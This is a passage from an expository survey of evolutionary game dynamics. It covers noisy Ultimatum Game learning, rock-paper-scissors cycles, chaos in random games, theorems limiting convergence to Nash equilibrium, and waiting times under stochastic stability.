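| 6 times | Never |

By comparison, low offers fell from 50% to 1% within ten units in the example above. Selection quickly moves proposers to high offers, and then noise slowly changes the responders. With ten times as much noise in both populations, the wait would be roughly ten times shorter. The jump between the second and third rows occurs because a stable and an unstable rest state merge and disappear when the ratio falls to about 5.83. Just below that value, acceptance still has to move slowly past the place where they used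 to be, an effect called a ghost.

### An Ultimatum Game with forty offers

The run described earlier, in which the most common offer first settled at 9 and ended at 1, is one of 25 that Gale and colleagues simulated with different combinations of noise. Proposers can offer any whole number of the 40 units, from 1 upwards, and each responder has a smallest acceptable offer in the same range. At the start, all of these strategies are equally common, and so are the strategies that confused players pick up. In each cell below, the number before the arrow is the most common offer when the shares first stopped changing in five decimal places, and the number after it is the most common offer once they had stopped changing in fifteen:

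| Proposers' noise | Responders' noise 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 → 7 | 7 → 2 | 7 → 1 | 7 → 1 | 7 → 1 |
| 1% | 9 → 9 | 9 → 7 | 9 → 3 | 9 → 1 | 9 → 1 |
| 0.1% | 9 → 9 | 9 → 9 | 9 → 7 | 9 → 3 | 9 → 1 |
| 0.01% | 9 → 9 | 9 → 9 | 9 → 9 | 9 → 7 | 9 → 1 |
| None | 9 → 9 | 9 → 9 | 9 → 9 | 9 → 9 | 9 → 9 |

In 21 of the 25 cases, the offer first settled at 9, usually after about 12 strategy reviews per player. By then at least 98% of proposers were making the same offer. Ten of these populations later moved to lower offers, including four that fell to 1. Apart from the case with no noise, the first offer to settle was also the final one only when responders were noisier than proposers.

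Whether the population stays at 9 or eventually leaves therefore depends on whether responders make more mistakes than proposers. Gale and colleagues argue that they should, because people pay less attention when little is at stake, and a responder who faces a tiny offer has little to lose by getting it wrong. When they let noise rise as the stakes fell, the offer ended at 9 for all 16 parameter settings they tried. On this view, people who refuse small offers will not eventually come to accept them.

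The argument is plausible, but the result also depends on what confused players do and on the payoffs. If confused responders mostly set very low minimums, the final offer falls. In the two-offer game, if an accepted low offer gave the proposer 5 instead of 3, a low offer would earn 2.5 on average when half of the responders accept it. That is more than the 2 from a high offer, so the population would move to low offers whichever side is noisier. The researchers warn against reading much into the figure of 9 out of 40.

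Lingering also requires players who respond weakly to small differences in payoff. If all responders switched to the better strategy as soon as it paid slightly more, the first few low offers would eliminate every rejecter. Gale and colleagues expect similar results, though not the same numbers, from almost any learning rule in which a strategy's growth rate rises smoothly with its payoff advantage.

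### Three games with similar equilibria

If rejecters survive because the pressure on them fades, games in which it does not fade should reach equilibrium quickly. Roth and Erev (1995), in *Learning in Extensive-Form Games*, compare three games whose subgame-perfect equilibria all give nearly everything to one side: the Ultimatum Game, a market game and a best-shot game. In the market game, several buyers (usually nine) bid for one object, and the seller can accept the highest bid. In the best-shot game, two players contribute to a public good in turn, and only the larger contribution counts. Subjects played ten rounds against changing opponents. The ultimatum and market data come from Israel, Japan, Slovenia and the United States.

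| Game | Subgame-perfect prediction | Behaviour by round 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Market | Price of 995 or 1,000 out of 1,000 tokens | At equilibrium in all four countries |
| Best shot | First player contributes nothing and earns $3.70; second contributes 4 units and earns $0.42 | Predicted outcome the most common one |
| Ultimatum | Proposer demands 995 or 1,000 out of 1,000 tokens | Most common demand 500 in the United States and Slovenia, 600 in Israel, 550 and 600 in Japan |

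The most common ultimatum demand in round 1 was 500 in every country, so experience made the countries less alike but brought none of them near the predicted equilibrium.

Roth and Erev explain this with a simple model of learning. Each player has a number for every strategy, called its propensity, and chooses strategies with probabilities proportional to their propensities. After each round, the player adds the payoff to the propensity of the strategy they used. Successful strategies become more likely, and learning slows as the propensities grow because each new payoff is a smaller share of the total.

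The learning model has three variants. In the cutoff model, players drop any strategy whose probability falls below 1%. In the experimentation model, a small part of each payoff, for example 5%, goes to neighbouring strategies, which keeps them in use. The forgetting model also includes experimentation, but shrinks every propensity by 0.1% each round, so old experience gradually loses weight.

In all three variants, the market game moves to equilibrium quickly and the first player in the best-shot game soon learns to contribute nothing. The Ultimatum Game, simplified to demands from 1 to 9 out of 10, takes much longer. In five simulations with random starting propensities, the variants looked much alike until about round 10,000. By round 1,000,000, the forgetting model had reached the equilibrium demand of 9 in all five, while the other two variants had not. Even the forgetting model was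 slow. In 100 simulations of it, the most common demand at round 100,000 was 9 in only 12 and 8 in another 80. In 100 simulations of the cutoff model, it was 6 or less in 59, and some of those had stopped for good at outcomes that weren't even Nash equilibria.

The simulations also reproduce some of the differences between countries. When Roth and Erev set the starting propensities to match the first two rounds of play, the most common demand in the simulations for Israel typically moved from 5 to 6 by about round 4, while for Slovenia it typically stayed at 5 for more than 1,000 rounds. This is impressive for such a simple model, but the evidence is limited because each country's starting point rests on no more than 60 demands and the simulations could be compared with only ten rounds of data. The fit also shows only that the same learning rule can carry an initial difference forward, not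 why the countries differed initially.

Proposers learn faster than responders because mistakes cost them more. A proposer whose extreme demand is refused gets nothing, when a more moderate demand could have earned over half of the money. The responder who refuses it loses only the small share that was offered. Proposers therefore give up extreme demands before responders learn to accept them, and after that responders rarely have the chance to learn.

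This is much less likely in the best-shot game. In a simplified version, Gale and colleagues calculate that first players gain from contributing only if fewer than about 11% of second players would contribute when the first player doesn't. Noise that pulls second players towards an even split quickly pushes that share above the threshold. In the market game, a losing bidder earns nothing, so the pressure to bid more continues as long as any profit remains.

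A rival explanation is that people reject low offers because they dislike unfair treatment. If so, the money payoffs are not their real payoffs, and high offers may be the equilibrium of the game they are actually playing rather than a state they will later leave. Subjects in the best-shot game accepted a split of $3.70 to $0.42, which is evidence against the simplest version of this idea. Gale and colleagues also object that a suitable notion of fairness can justify almost any outcome. Still, the first experiments could not distinguish a lasting preference for fairness from very slow learning, because their responders had few opportunities to learn.

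In *Relative versus Absolute Speed of Adjustment in Strategic Environments*, Cooper, Feltovich and colleagues (2003) varied how much experience proposers and responders accumulated in the ultimatum game. Their design made the predicted learning by responders observable for the first time. This supports the view that at least some rejection is unfinished learning, though a concern for fairness may still keep the rejection rate from falling below a certain level.

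### Should theory predict the medium run or the long run?

Roth and Erev argue that predictions for the intermediate term, roughly when learning begins to level off, may matter more than predictions for the limit. One reason is that environments change. None of the annual labour markets Roth had studied had gone more than 50 rounds without a change large enough to create a new game.

Their other reason is that every model leaves things out. Small omitted influences hardly matter while learning is fast, but they can determine where behaviour goes once learning has almost stopped. In the forty-offer simulations, with noise affecting 1 proposer in 10,000, the offer first settled at 9 in each of three cases. It ended at 1 if responders made no mistakes, at 7 if 1 responder in 10,000 did, and at 9 if 1 in 1,000 did. Such rates would be very hard to measure in a laboratory.

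Gale and colleagues reply that long-run predictions often depend only on broad features of learning, such as which side is noisier, while medium-run predictions depend on its details. Both sets of simulations count against this as a general rule. Roth and Erev's variants gave similar results for thousands of rounds and then diverged, and in the forty-offer game the first offer to settle varied far less with noise than the final one. But the three learning models share the same basic rule, so their agreement is weak evidence of how a very different kind of learner would behave. Medium-run forecasts also need data on how people start, which theory does not supply. Roth and Erev could not have used their models to predict the difference between Israel and Slovenia without data from the opening rounds in each country.

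The disagreement matters little for the market game, where behaviour reaches the long-run prediction so soon that either approach works. Roth and Erev conjecture that predictions shared by simple learning models and traditional equilibrium theory will generally be reliable. For games like the Ultimatum Game, Gale and colleagues would rather design experiments that reach the long run than build theories of the medium run. They point to a complicated bargaining experiment in which high payments and good computer graphics brought subjects very close to equilibrium in fewer than 40 rounds. In Roth and Erev's simulations of the Ultimatum Game, the only variant that regularly reached the subgame-perfect demand of 9 usually took more than 100,000 rounds.

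## Which games never settle, or take impractically long?

Most of the populations described so far move toward an equilibrium, even if slowly. In some games, however, selection drives the population away from the only equilibrium, and it never settles.

### Rock-paper-scissors

In rock-paper-scissors, let a win pay b, a loss cost a and a tie pay nothing. The only Nash equilibrium is an even mixture of the three strategies. If their shares are x, y and z, the product xyz is largest at this equilibrium and falls to zero when a strategy disappears. Under the replicator equation, the logarithm of each share changes at a rate equal to the strategy's payoff minus the average, and adding up the three rates gives

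d/dt ln(xyz) = (b − a) × (1 − 3(xy + yz + zx))

The last bracket is zero at the equilibrium and positive everywhere else. If a win adds more to a player's payoff than a loss subtracts, the product therefore rises and the population spirals in to the equilibrium. If the two amounts are equal, the product stays constant and the population circles the equilibrium forever. If a loss subtracts more, the product falls and the population spirals outwards.

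As the population nears the boundary, it passes close to the all-rock, all-paper and all-scissors states in turn. Each of these states is a saddle, and mathematicians call a loop of saddles a heteroclinic cycle. The population stays near each saddle for longer than it stayed near the one before.

Suppose that a stay near all rock lasts T units of time, from when scissors drops below 1% of the population to when paper rises above 1%. During the stay, scissors players lose almost every encounter that isn't a tie, so their share shrinks by a factor of e^(aT). Once paper has taken over, scissors becomes the winning strategy and grows at rate b. To get back to 1%, it needs aT/b units of time. The next stay is therefore a/b times as long as the last. (The moves between saddles add a roughly constant amount, which soon stops mattering.)

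With a = 2 and b = 1, each stay lasts twice as long as the one before, so if the first lasts 10 units of time, the eleventh lasts about 10,240. Small timing errors also double with each stay. If the first stay lasts 10.1 units instead of 10, the eleventh begins about 100 units later.

Gaunersdorfer (1991), in *Time Averages for Heteroclinic Attractors*, proves more generally that when payoffs differ between strategies, the population approaches the cycle if the product of the three losses exceeds the product of the three wins.

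A natural way to rescue the equilibrium prediction is to average over time. This works when the population circles at a constant distance, because its average mixture then converges to the equilibrium. It fails when the stays keep growing. With a = 2 and b = 1, the latest stay makes up about half of all the time that has passed, the one before it a quarter, and so on. The average mixture since the start therefore depends on when we measure it:

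| End of a late stay near | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| All rock | 57% | 14% | 29% |
| All paper | 29% | 57% | 14% |
| All scissors | 14% | 29% | 57% |

The average never stops moving around a triangle whose corners are these three mixtures. Gaunersdorfer shows that the triangle shrinks to a point as a/b approaches 1. When a/b is 1.1, each strategy's average share moves only between about 30% and 37%.

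Real populations cannot follow this path for long, because the stays keep growing only when selection acts alone. At the start of the eleventh stay, the strategy that will take over next has a share of about 1 in 10⁴⁴⁴⁹. In any finite population it would have died out long before, leaving the population stuck in one of the three pure states, and it is practically impossible to predict which one. Mutation can prevent this extinction. If it keeps every share above one in a million, the next strategy needs only about 9 time units to reach 1%, so the stays stop growing and the population cycles steadily. *Random perturbations of heteroclinic attractors* (1990) estimates the average time per round under small random noise.

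### Cycles in the laboratory

*Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game* (Cason, Friedman and Hopkins, 2013) tested whether people's strategies also cycle. In each of 11 sessions, eight subjects played against the group's average choice for 25 three-minute periods. They could choose any mixture of the three strategies by clicking on a triangle whose colours showed what each mixture would currently earn.

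The two main games have the same equilibrium (25% rock, 25% paper and 50% scissors) and the same equilibrium payoff of 48. In the unstable game, a win gives 12, 12 or 6 more than a tie, depending on the strategy, and a loss gives 60, 60 or 30 less. The stable game swaps the win and loss amounts. A third game reverses which strategy beats which.

When choices took effect gradually, with a move from one pure strategy to another taking 10 seconds, the groups typically circled the equilibrium about ten times in three minutes. They circled in the opposite direction in the third game, as the theory predicts. The cycles were significantly larger in the unstable game than in the stable one.

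Two results fit the theory less well. In the stable game the cycles should have died out, but in the continuous-time treatments they persisted at a distance of about 0.1 from the equilibrium, compared with 0.94 for a population that plays only rock. In the unstable game, the replicator equation predicts that the cycles grow until they reach the boundary, but they stayed well short of it. Cason and colleagues find that a model in which players move towards their best reply, with some mistakes, fits better. Their subjects could return to an unused strategy with one click, whereas under the replicator equation a rare strategy has to grow back from almost nothing. The experiment therefore supports cycling but provides little evidence on whether the stays near each strategy grow longer.

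The cycles also changed the average outcome. If players always moved towards their exact best reply, the unstable game would produce a triangular cycle averaging 24% rock, 31% paper and 45% scissors. The observed averages were closer to these shares than to the equilibrium, with paper at 28% to 34% in the four treatments. Average payoffs were also above the equilibrium value of 48.

Cason and colleagues found no clear cycles in the stable game in the treatments where subjects chose simultaneously every 9 seconds. *A Comment on "Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game"* (2013) corrects two mathematical mistakes in their counting method and finds significant cycles in all of these treatments.

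### When each step is large

Populations and learners that change in discrete steps can also overshoot an equilibrium. In *On the Discrete-Time Origins of the Replicator Dynamics*, Falniowski and Mertikopoulos compare three models that approach the replicator equation as the steps become very small. They apply the models to two-strategy games in which each strategy does worse as it becomes more common. In a biological model of reproduction, the population converges for any step size. In a model of imitation, large steps can lead to convergence, instability or chaos, depending on the equilibrium. With the exponential-weights learning algorithm, every equilibrium becomes unstable once the steps are large enough.

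The earlier Hawk-Dove game with v = 2 and c = 4 illustrates the last case. At equilibrium, half the population escalates. When a share x escalates, the advantage of escalating is 1 − 2x. With exponential weights and a step of length d, the log-odds of escalating change by d(1 − 2x) at each step. The population returns to equilibrium if d is less than 4. With d = 6 and 60% escalators at the start, the share goes to 31%, 81%, 9% and 93%, then alternates between about 7% and 93%. Under the replicator equation, the share would approach 50% smoothly.

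In this example, the gain from leaving the more crowded strategy is the same whichever strategy that is. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos prove that if the two gains differ, large enough steps lead to chaos, where populations that start almost identically repeatedly drift apart. So a game with two strategies and a single stable equilibrium can become unpredictable when players respond too strongly in each round. The continuous equation can also be chaotic, but not with only two strategies in one population. Yuzuru Sato and colleagues found chaos when two players learn rock-paper-scissors with replicator dynamics and one player's gain is always the other's loss.

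### Random games with many strategies

To measure how often play fails to settle, Galla and Farmer (2011) generated games at random in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*. They gave each of two players 50 strategies and drew the payoffs from a normal distribution. The players kept a running score for every strategy, gradually forgot old payoffs, and chose strategies with higher scores more often. Without forgetting, this rule corresponds to replicator dynamics.

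The results depended mainly on how quickly players forgot and how far their interests conflicted. When one player's gain was close to the other's loss and memories were short, play settled down. With long memories and roughly unrelated payoffs, play usually ended in a repeating cycle or chaos. In some runs, play followed a complicated path for a long time and then suddenly collapsed to a fixed point.

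Short memories help because they limit how far a strategy's score can fall behind. In one chaotic run with a long memory, the probability of playing one strategy fell as low as 10⁻⁷². A learner can still return to an unused strategy if it keeps calculating what that strategy would have earned, but a population that breeds or imitates would have lost it. These results therefore apply more directly to such learners than to real populations.

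Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer (2017), in *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games*, explain much of this by looking only at best replies. Suppose that two players take turns, each choosing the best reply to the other's last move. They end up either at a pure equilibrium, in which each player uses a single strategy, or in a cycle. The researchers' counting formula gives these results for random games with unrelated payoffs:

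| Where best replies can end up | 2 strategies each | 30 strategies each |
|---|---|---|
| Only at equilibria | 87.5% of games | 16% |
| At equilibria or in cycles, depending on the start | 0% | 48% |
| Only in cycles | 12.5% | 36% |

Cycles are more common when the players' interests conflict. When each player has ten strategies and the correlation between their payoffs is −0.7, only 2.7% of games have no cycle. If the players' interests are strongly aligned, cycles stay rare even with many strategies.

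Pangallo and colleagues then simulated six learning rules, including replicator dynamics and fictitious play, in which players choose the best reply to their opponent's average past behaviour. They used 1,000 random games, each with 20 strategies per player and 100 starting points. Best-reply cycles explained more than three quarters of the variation in how often each rule failed to converge. The match was far from exact, since some games without cycles failed to converge and some with cycles converged.

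The simulations of reinforcement learning and fictitious play ran for 5,000 steps, and a run counted as convergent only if play barely changed over the last 1,000. This test cannot distinguish a game that never settles from one that would have settled at step 50,000.

Adding players makes unique, stable outcomes rarer still. In *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016) calculate that, for random games with very many strategies, the range of learning parameters that reliably leads to a single fixed point shrinks to zero as the number of players grows. Outside that range, play tends towards chaos when players' interests conflict and towards one of several equilibria when they are shared. The result rests mostly on approximate theory because simulations soon become impossible, with 100 billion payoffs in a game of just ten players and ten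 strategies each.

Large random games can slow down in the same way as rock-paper-scissors. In simulations by Pangallo and colleagues, rules with no memory loss, including replicator dynamics, often produced runs in which one strategy after another took over, and the time between takeovers grew exponentially. The generalized Lotka–Volterra equations, which ecologists use to model competing species, are equivalent to the replicator equation. A model of a large ecosystem with random interactions can therefore slow down too, as species that have nearly vanished take longer and longer to recover. Steady, low-level immigration would limit the delay, as mutation does in rock-paper-scissors.

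How well these results describe real games depends on how closely those games resemble random ones. Pangallo and colleagues draw a parallel with the work of the ecologist Robert May, who showed in the 1970s that large random ecosystems tend to be unstable. Many real ecosystems have lasted a long time, so they are evidently not random, and ecologists are still working out how they differ. Markets, auctions and traffic rules are also products of design or selection, so they may not be random either. The figures above are a reasonable starting point for a complicated game we know nothing about, but knowing that its players share a goal, for example, should change the estimate a great deal.

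### What no rule can guarantee

Particular learning rules fail in particular games. Several theorems, each under different assumptions, limit the possibility of finding a rule that works in all of them.

Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell proved in 2003 that no smooth, deterministic, uncoupled rule converges to a Nash equilibrium in every game. A rule is uncoupled if a player's adjustments do not depend on the other players' payoffs, as in replicator dynamics with separate populations and most models of learning. In *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022), Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues point out that some random uncoupled rules almost certainly reach an approximate equilibrium, where nobody can gain more than a small amount by switching. But a random search can be impractically slow. Ten players with ten strategies each have ten billion combinations, and perhaps only one is an equilibrium.

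Milionis and colleagues drop the assumption that players know only their own payoffs and allow any deterministic rule that changes behaviour continuously and depends only on the current state. Their theorem uses a two-player variant of rock-paper-scissors whose Nash equilibria form a closed loop. They prove that no such rule can make this loop exactly the set where all play settles. Roughly speaking, the possible mixtures of strategies form a solid shape without a hole, and no continuous motion can shrink it onto a ring. They also prove a version for approximate equilibria, which covers a range of similar games. With payoffs between 0 and 1, it holds even if players could still gain up to about 0.09 by switching.

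The 2022 paper presents its theorem as proof that, under any rule, some starting points never lead to equilibrium. *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (2026), by Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, two of whom also worked on the original theorem, explains that the theorem proves less than this. The theorem concerns a strong form of convergence to all the equilibria in the loop together. A rule that moves in a straight line to one chosen equilibrium does converge from every start. The exact version of the theorem also needs a game with an unusual coincidence in its payoffs. For two-player games without such coincidences, rules that converge always exist.

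Players can move straight to an equilibrium only if they already know where it is. Computing a Nash equilibrium is among the hardest problems in PPAD, a class of problems that always have a solution but for which nobody knows a fast general method. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that if a rule with easily computed steps always converges to equilibrium, then P = PPAD, meaning that every problem in the class can be solved quickly. They prove a weaker result for rules that come with an easily computed measure of progress that falls at every step. Such a rule cannot exist unless PPAD equals a class thought to be smaller, which most experts consider unlikely.

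The conjecture concerns whether play converges at all, even after exponentially many steps. A limit on speed follows more directly from the difficulty of computing approximate equilibria, which is as hard as any problem in PPAD. If a deterministic rule had easily computed steps and always came close to equilibrium after a number of steps polynomial in the size of the game, running it would compute an approximate equilibrium in polynomial time. So unless P = PPAD, every such rule must take more than polynomially many steps in some games, or never get close to equilibrium in them.

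Hart and Yishay Mansour (2010) found a limit that holds regardless of computing power. If each player initially knows only their own payoffs, the number of bits the players must exchange to reach a Nash equilibrium grows exponentially with the number of players in the worst case. The size of the game grows just as fast, which makes the result less damning. With 30 players and two strategies each, every player's payoff table has more than a billion entries.

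### Millions of rounds to a shared goal

These theorems cover all games, including complicated conflicts. Convergence can also be slow when two players have identical payoffs and a single best outcome. Fictitious play always converges in such games, but Panageas, Patris and colleagues (2023) prove in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Fictitious Play in Potential Games* that the time this takes can grow faster than exponentially with the number of strategies.

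With four strategies each, their game looks like this, and both players receive the number shown:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 6 | 7 | 0 |
| Row 3 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| Row 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The only equilibrium is the 7. Suppose play starts at the 1 in the bottom left corner. The players then move in a spiral to 2, 3, 4 and so on. At each stage, one player has a new strategy that earns just 1 more per round than the old one. That player switches only when the new strategy's total over all past rounds catches up with the old one's, and the gap to close grows at every stage.

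Working through the rounds gives these times, with the range depending on how players break ties:

| Strategies per player | First round in which they play the best outcome |
|---|---|
| 2 | 3 to 4 |
| 4 | 553 to 1,026 |
| 6 | 2.6 to 4.7 million |

Even then, the players' average behaviour, which is what converges in fictitious play, still has to catch up. A random start does not remove the problem. With n strategies, one start in n² is the bad corner, so the average wait is at least 1/n² of the wait from there. However, the proof depends on a carefully constructed game and on players who weigh all past rounds equally. Equal weighting also caused the long chains of elimination described earlier, and discounting old payoffs shortened them.

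Too little memory can also cause exponential delays. *The importance of memory for price discovery in decentralized markets* (Leshno and Pradelski, 2021) studies markets in which workers and firms meet at random and form a new match if both gain. In its example, every match produces 10 units of value and there are slightly more firms than workers, so competition should push almost all of that value into wages. But when more than five sixths of the workers earn the right wage, the next change in that number has at least a 5/8 probability of being a decrease. With 600 workers, a market that starts with five sixths or fewer earning the right wage needs more than 10²² such changes on average to reach equilibrium.

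This holds for any rule in which agents respond only to their current match and payoff. If unmatched agents remember what they last earned and gradually lower their demands, the time provably becomes polynomial, provided that all the jobs a firm could fill or a worker could take are alike. Simulations suggest that the same rule also works in more varied markets.

### How much the worst cases matter

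A worst-case theorem shows only that some game never settles or takes impractically long. *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023) proves a much more hopeful result for games without exact ties that have many players and relatively few strategies each. In all but an exponentially small fraction of such games that have a pure Nash equilibrium, a simple rule almost surely reaches one.

This theorem and the finding that chaos becomes more common as players are added apply under different conditions. Sanders and colleagues consider games with a very large number of strategies per player and a particular deterministic learning rule. The theorem requires far more players than strategies and lets the theorist choose the rule. It also excludes games without a pure equilibrium, and it guarantees only that play reaches equilibrium eventually, which is not enough to forecast whether it will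 do so by a given time.

Another option is to predict something weaker than a Nash equilibrium. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, no player could have earned more on average by sticking to one fixed strategy while everyone else behaved as they did. The replicator equation approaches this condition quickly in any game. The logarithm of a strategy's share grows by the total amount by which it has out-earned the population average. Since no share can exceed 1, this total cannot exceed ln(1/x₀), where x₀ is the strategy's starting share. With 50 equally common strategies at the start, the limit is 3.9, so after 391 units of time no fixed strategy can have out-earned the population by more than 0.01 per unit of time.

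The bound holds even in the rock-paper-scissors game with ever-longer stays. After a late stay near all rock, the average mixture is 57% rock, 14% paper and 29% scissors. Against that mixture, rock and paper both earn 0 and scissors earns −1, so no fixed strategy would have earned more than the population's average payoff, which is close to 0.

Play meets this prediction quickly, but the prediction allows a wide range of behavior. It describes averages over the whole history, not what anyone will do at a given time. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos cite an example by Yannick Viossat and Andriy Zapechelnyuk in which players satisfy the condition at all times while using only strictly dominated strategies.

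A third reply is to predict the cycle or chaotic pattern itself. Biggar and colleagues propose replacing the Nash equilibrium with a description of where the replicator equation leads from each starting point. They conjecture that fast algorithms can list all of a game's possible long-run patterns and determine which one a given start leads to, and they report recent progress on the first task. Mukhopadhyay and Chakraborty (2021), in *Periodic Orbit can be Evolutionarily Stable*, extend evolutionary stability to cycles in a discrete-generation version of the replicator equation. Their stability condition weights each generation's payoffs by the probability that two randomly chosen individuals use different strategies. They prove that a cycle meets this condition if nearby populations return to it.

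Such predictions are more useful for some patterns than for others. In the laboratory games, theory correctly predicted the direction of the cycles and closely predicted the average mixture of strategies. Galla and Farmer argue that an observer could forecast play in a simple cycle from past data, but would need an unrealistic amount of data to forecast chaotic play involving dozens of strategies at once. A population also takes time to reach its long-run pattern, even when that pattern is not a fixed point, so predicting cycles instead of equilibria still leaves open how long convergence takes.

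## How long until chance moves a population out of the wrong equilibrium?

Selection alone cannot move a population from one stable equilibrium to another, but in a finite population, random mistakes eventually can. In the earlier Stag Hunt, where a hare is worth 2 and a share of a stag is worth 3, this happens when mistakes push the proportion of stag hunters across the tipping point of two thirds.

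### Best replies with occasional errors

Two papers from 1993 developed this observation into a theory of which equilibrium to expect. Mailath and colleagues study a population of fixed size in which successful strategies spread, while mutations keep switching some people to another strategy. In the simplest version, everyone plays the best reply to what the population did in the last period, except that each person errs with a small probability ε. In *The Evolution of Conventions* (Young 1993), players know only some of what others did in the past, play the best reply to that, and occasionally make a mistake. In both models, the population typically spends almost all of its time at one equilibrium when errors are rare.

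That equilibrium is the stochastically stable one. To find it, theorists keep the population size and error rate fixed, let the process run until the fraction of time spent in each state settles, and then let the error rate go to zero. The order matters because if errors disappeared first, the population would stay at whichever equilibrium it reached. Chassang contrasts this with evolutionary stability, which assumes an unlimited population and a single small group of mutants. A population can return to the same state after any such group appears, yet still be moved out of it by a rare series of mutations.

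In a large population playing a two-strategy coordination game, the stochastically stable equilibrium is the risk-dominant one, in which everyone plays the strategy that does better against an even split. This equilibrium's basin of attraction covers more than half of all mixtures, so more people must err to leave it than to leave the other equilibrium. In the Stag Hunt here, the risk-dominant equilibrium is all hare. More than two thirds of the population must err together to leave it, compared with more than a third to leave all stag.

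The "wrong" equilibrium in this theory can therefore be the one where everybody earns more. Mailath and colleagues point out that if the worst payoff is the same for both strategies, the risk-dominant equilibrium is also the one with the higher payoff. The Stag Hunt would meet this condition if a hare hunter paired with a stag hunter also caught nothing.

### The wait for enough errors

Suppose that everyone revises in each period and errs with probability 0.05. The probability that at least k of N people err in the same period is

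P = Σ C(N, j) × 0.05ʲ × 0.95ᴺ⁻ʲ, summed over j from k to N,

where C(N, j) is the number of ways to choose j people out of N. In a population of 10, it takes 4 errors to leave all stag, since 3 would leave 70% hunting stag, just above the tipping point. The probability of exactly 4 errors is 210 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95⁶, or 0.000965. Adding 0.000061 for 5 errors and 0.000003 for 6 or more gives 0.00103. The expected wait is 1 divided by this, about 970 periods.

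With 100 people, leaving the wrong equilibrium takes at least 34 errors in the same period. The probability of that is 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁹, so the expected wait is about 8 × 10¹⁸ periods. If people revised once a second, that would be about 250 billion years.

| Population | Errors needed to leave all stag | Expected wait in periods |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 970 |
| 20 | 7 | 29,000 |
| 50 | 17 | 6.5 billion |
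| 100 | 34 | 8 × 10¹⁸ |

As a population grows from 10 to 100 people, each additional person lengthens the wait by about 50% on average. This growth depends heavily on people making errors independently. If a shared confusion made everyone err at once in 1 period out of 1,000, the population would wait no more than 1,000 periods on average, whatever its size.

Making errors rarer sharpens the prediction, but it also delays the moment when the prediction becomes relevant. With 10 people:

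| Error probability | Wait to leave all stag | Wait to leave all hare | Fraction of time at all stag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78 | 110,000 | 0.07% |
| 5% | 970 | 12 million | 0.008% |
| 1% | 500,000 | 860 billion | 0.00006% |

At an error rate of 1%, the theory is almost exactly right about where the population spends its time in the long run, but a population that starts with everyone playing stag will probably still be there after 100,000 periods.

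The same tension exists in models that add continuous noise to the replicator equation. *Metastability in Stochastic Replicator Dynamics* (Avrachenkov and Borkar, 2018) traces this approach to Dean Foster and Peyton Young. It describes metastable states as stable equilibria of the noiseless equation where the population spends almost none of its time in the ultralong run, but where it may stay for the entire period of observation. When noise is small but not too small, an observer can see the population jump abruptly from one equilibrium to another. With less noise, the observer sees only the equilibrium the population is already in.

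Chassang suggests that stochastic stability may be a better guide than evolutionary stability to the medium-run evolution of AI agents. But stochastic stability describes the ultralong run, which can take an extremely long time to arrive in a large population with independent errors. The figures above are therefore a reason not to apply it to the medium run without first calculating the waiting time.

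### One large jump or several small steps

For games with more than two equilibria, Ellison (2000), in *Basins of Attraction, Long-Run Stochastic Stability, and the Speed of Step-by-Step Evolution*, introduced measures that show both which equilibrium is stochastically stable and how long the population takes to reach it. Norman (2003), in *Step-by-Step Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, restates them as follows:

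- The radius of an equilibrium is the smallest number of errors that takes the population out of its basin of attraction.
- The coradius is the number of errors needed to reach the equilibrium from the worst starting point, using the cheapest route.
- The modified coradius gives credit for resting places on the way. It subtracts from the cost of a route the radius of every intermediate equilibrium that the route passes through.

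If an equilibrium's radius is larger than its modified coradius, the equilibrium is stochastically stable, and as the error rate ε falls, the expected wait to reach it grows no faster than 1/ε raised to the power of the modified coradius. In the 10-person Stag Hunt, all hare has a radius of 7 and a coradius of 4. There are no resting places, so the modified coradius is also 4, and the wait is proportional to 1/ε⁴ when errors are rare. Making errors ten times rarer then makes the wait ten thousand times longer.

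A population can change conventions much sooner if it can settle at intermediate conventions along the way. Suppose that a change requires ten particular people to err in the same period, each with probability 0.01. The expected wait is 10²⁰ periods. Now add four intermediate conventions, each two errors away from the next. A given pair of errors happens once in 10,000 periods on average. Even if the population is as likely to step back as forward at each intermediate convention, it completes all five steps in about 150,000 periods on average. It no longer needs ten errors at once, because it can settle after every two. The route still requires ten errors in total, but subtracting a radius of 2 for each of the four intermediate conventions leaves a modified coradius of 2.

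Ellison also uses these measures to extend risk dominance to games with any number of strategies. If a strategy is the best reply whenever at least half of the others play it, the equilibrium where everyone plays it is stochastically stable. Biologists have adopted the measures too. The 2025 paper *Symbiosis emergence and abandonment in nature* treats symbiosis as a coordination game and compares radius and coradius to find which outcome lasts once mutations occur.

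The test may not give an answer when players in a population have different attitudes to risk. *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (2026) studies players who care about risk as well as average payoff. It uses an entropic measure that values a gamble at −(1/r) × ln(average of e^(−r × payoff)), where r is positive for cautious players and negative for bold ones. In the Stag Hunt, setting r to 1 moves the tipping point from 67% to just under 91%, and setting it to −1 moves it to about 33%. If r is −1 for every player, all stag is harder to leave than all hare, so all stag is the stochastically stable equilibrium.

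Now let 75 bold and 25 cautious hunters play together. All hare and all stag are still equilibria, but there is also a split in which the bold hunt stag and the cautious hunt hare. These are the cheapest moves between them:

| Move | Errors needed |
|---|---|
| All hare to split | 34 |
| Split to all hare | 42 |
| Split to all stag | 16 |
| All stag to split | 10 |

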